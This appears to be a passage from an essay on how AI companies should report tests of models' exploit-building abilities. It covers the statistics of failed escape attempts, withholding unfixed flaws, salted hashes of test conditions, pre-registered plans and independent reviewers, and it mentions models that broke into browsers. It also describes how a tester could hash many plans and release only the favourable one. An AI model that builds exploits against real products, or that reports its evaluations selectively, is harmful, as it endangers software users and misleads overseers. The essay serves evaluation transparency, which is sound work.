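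A small repeat can be worthwhile if nobody reads too much into it. Suppose the model makes ten fresh attempts against the full browser and never escapes. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten failures can't rule out a rate that high. After fifty failures, the highest rate not ruled out would be about 6%. Both figures assume independent attempts, so the failures would rule out less if the model kept returning to the same two flaws. A single success would show that the model can escape, however few attempts the testers made.

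### When detail could help an attacker

Publishing more details of an exploit test could help someone carry out the attack. This is a good reason to withhold the exploit and a description of how it works, neither of which is on the list. An attacker learns very little from knowing that a test ran on a particular operating system with address randomisation on, that it took 12 hours, or that a human chose the flaw.

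Some of the ten items can still be sensitive. Naming a product with an unfixed flaw shows attackers where to search, and a model that found the flaw once could presumably find it again for somebody else. Describing how a model's safeguards were bypassed would help anyone who wanted to misuse that model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies leave out such details and give them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then provides a statement for the report. A company that does this loses no credit under STREAM.

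An unfixed flaw justifies delaying part of a report, but not publishing only the claim. OpenAI withheld the name of the browser that GPT-6 Astra broke into, but it disclosed the starting material, the limits on human help and the hours the work took. It didn't name the protections missing from the first build, which may have been justified, since an unusual protection could identify the browser.

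Anthropic disclosed less about its browser chains in April. It could have said whether the chain to the kernel was the same as the four-flaw exploit, and which steps its researchers contributed, without identifying any product. Those details would have been more useful to readers than the names of the browsers.

A company could also publish a hash of the test conditions, as Anthropic did for its exploits. It would fill in all ten items at the time of the test, publish the hash, and release the file after the fix. Readers would then know that nobody had revised the account of the human help after the hash was published.

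The company needs to add a long random string to such a file before hashing it, or someone could identify the browser by trying every possible file. Suppose the file is a standard form that records one of four browsers, one of 100 versions, and whether each of eight defences is on or off. That allows 4 × 100 × 2⁸, or 102,400, possible files. An ordinary computer could hash all of them in about a second and find the one that matches.

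Hashes are also useful before a test. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to state whether they decided what a score would mean before or after they saw it, but readers currently have to trust the answer. A dated hash of the test plan would let them check it, provided the company committed to releasing every plan it hashed. Otherwise, it could hash a dozen plans and release only the one that turned out well. A hash also wouldn't reveal a mistake, such as a statement that all defences were on when one was off.

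Finding such mistakes takes an outside reviewer with access to the test, which is still rare in AI testing generally. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their data had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. The organisations may have used different set-ups, so the differences don't necessarily mean that anyone was wrong. But a reader who sees only one score doesn't know whether another set-up would have changed it.

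"An independent expert reviewed this result" could mean that the expert ran the exploit on a fresh copy of the product, or that they read a draft and found it plausible. The reviewer should state which of the ten items they checked and how. They should also disclose who paid them and whether the company could veto what they wrote, since readers can't examine the evidence themselves.

The software's maker is a natural reviewer for some of the items, because it will receive the details of the flaw anyway and knows best which defences its product ships with. But it also has an interest in telling the public that those defences held, so a government institute or another security company would be a better judge of the overall claim. Any reviewer needs to examine the target software directly. A reviewer who had read only the early notes from OpenAI's browser test would probably have missed the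 weaker build, as the company's own experts did at first.
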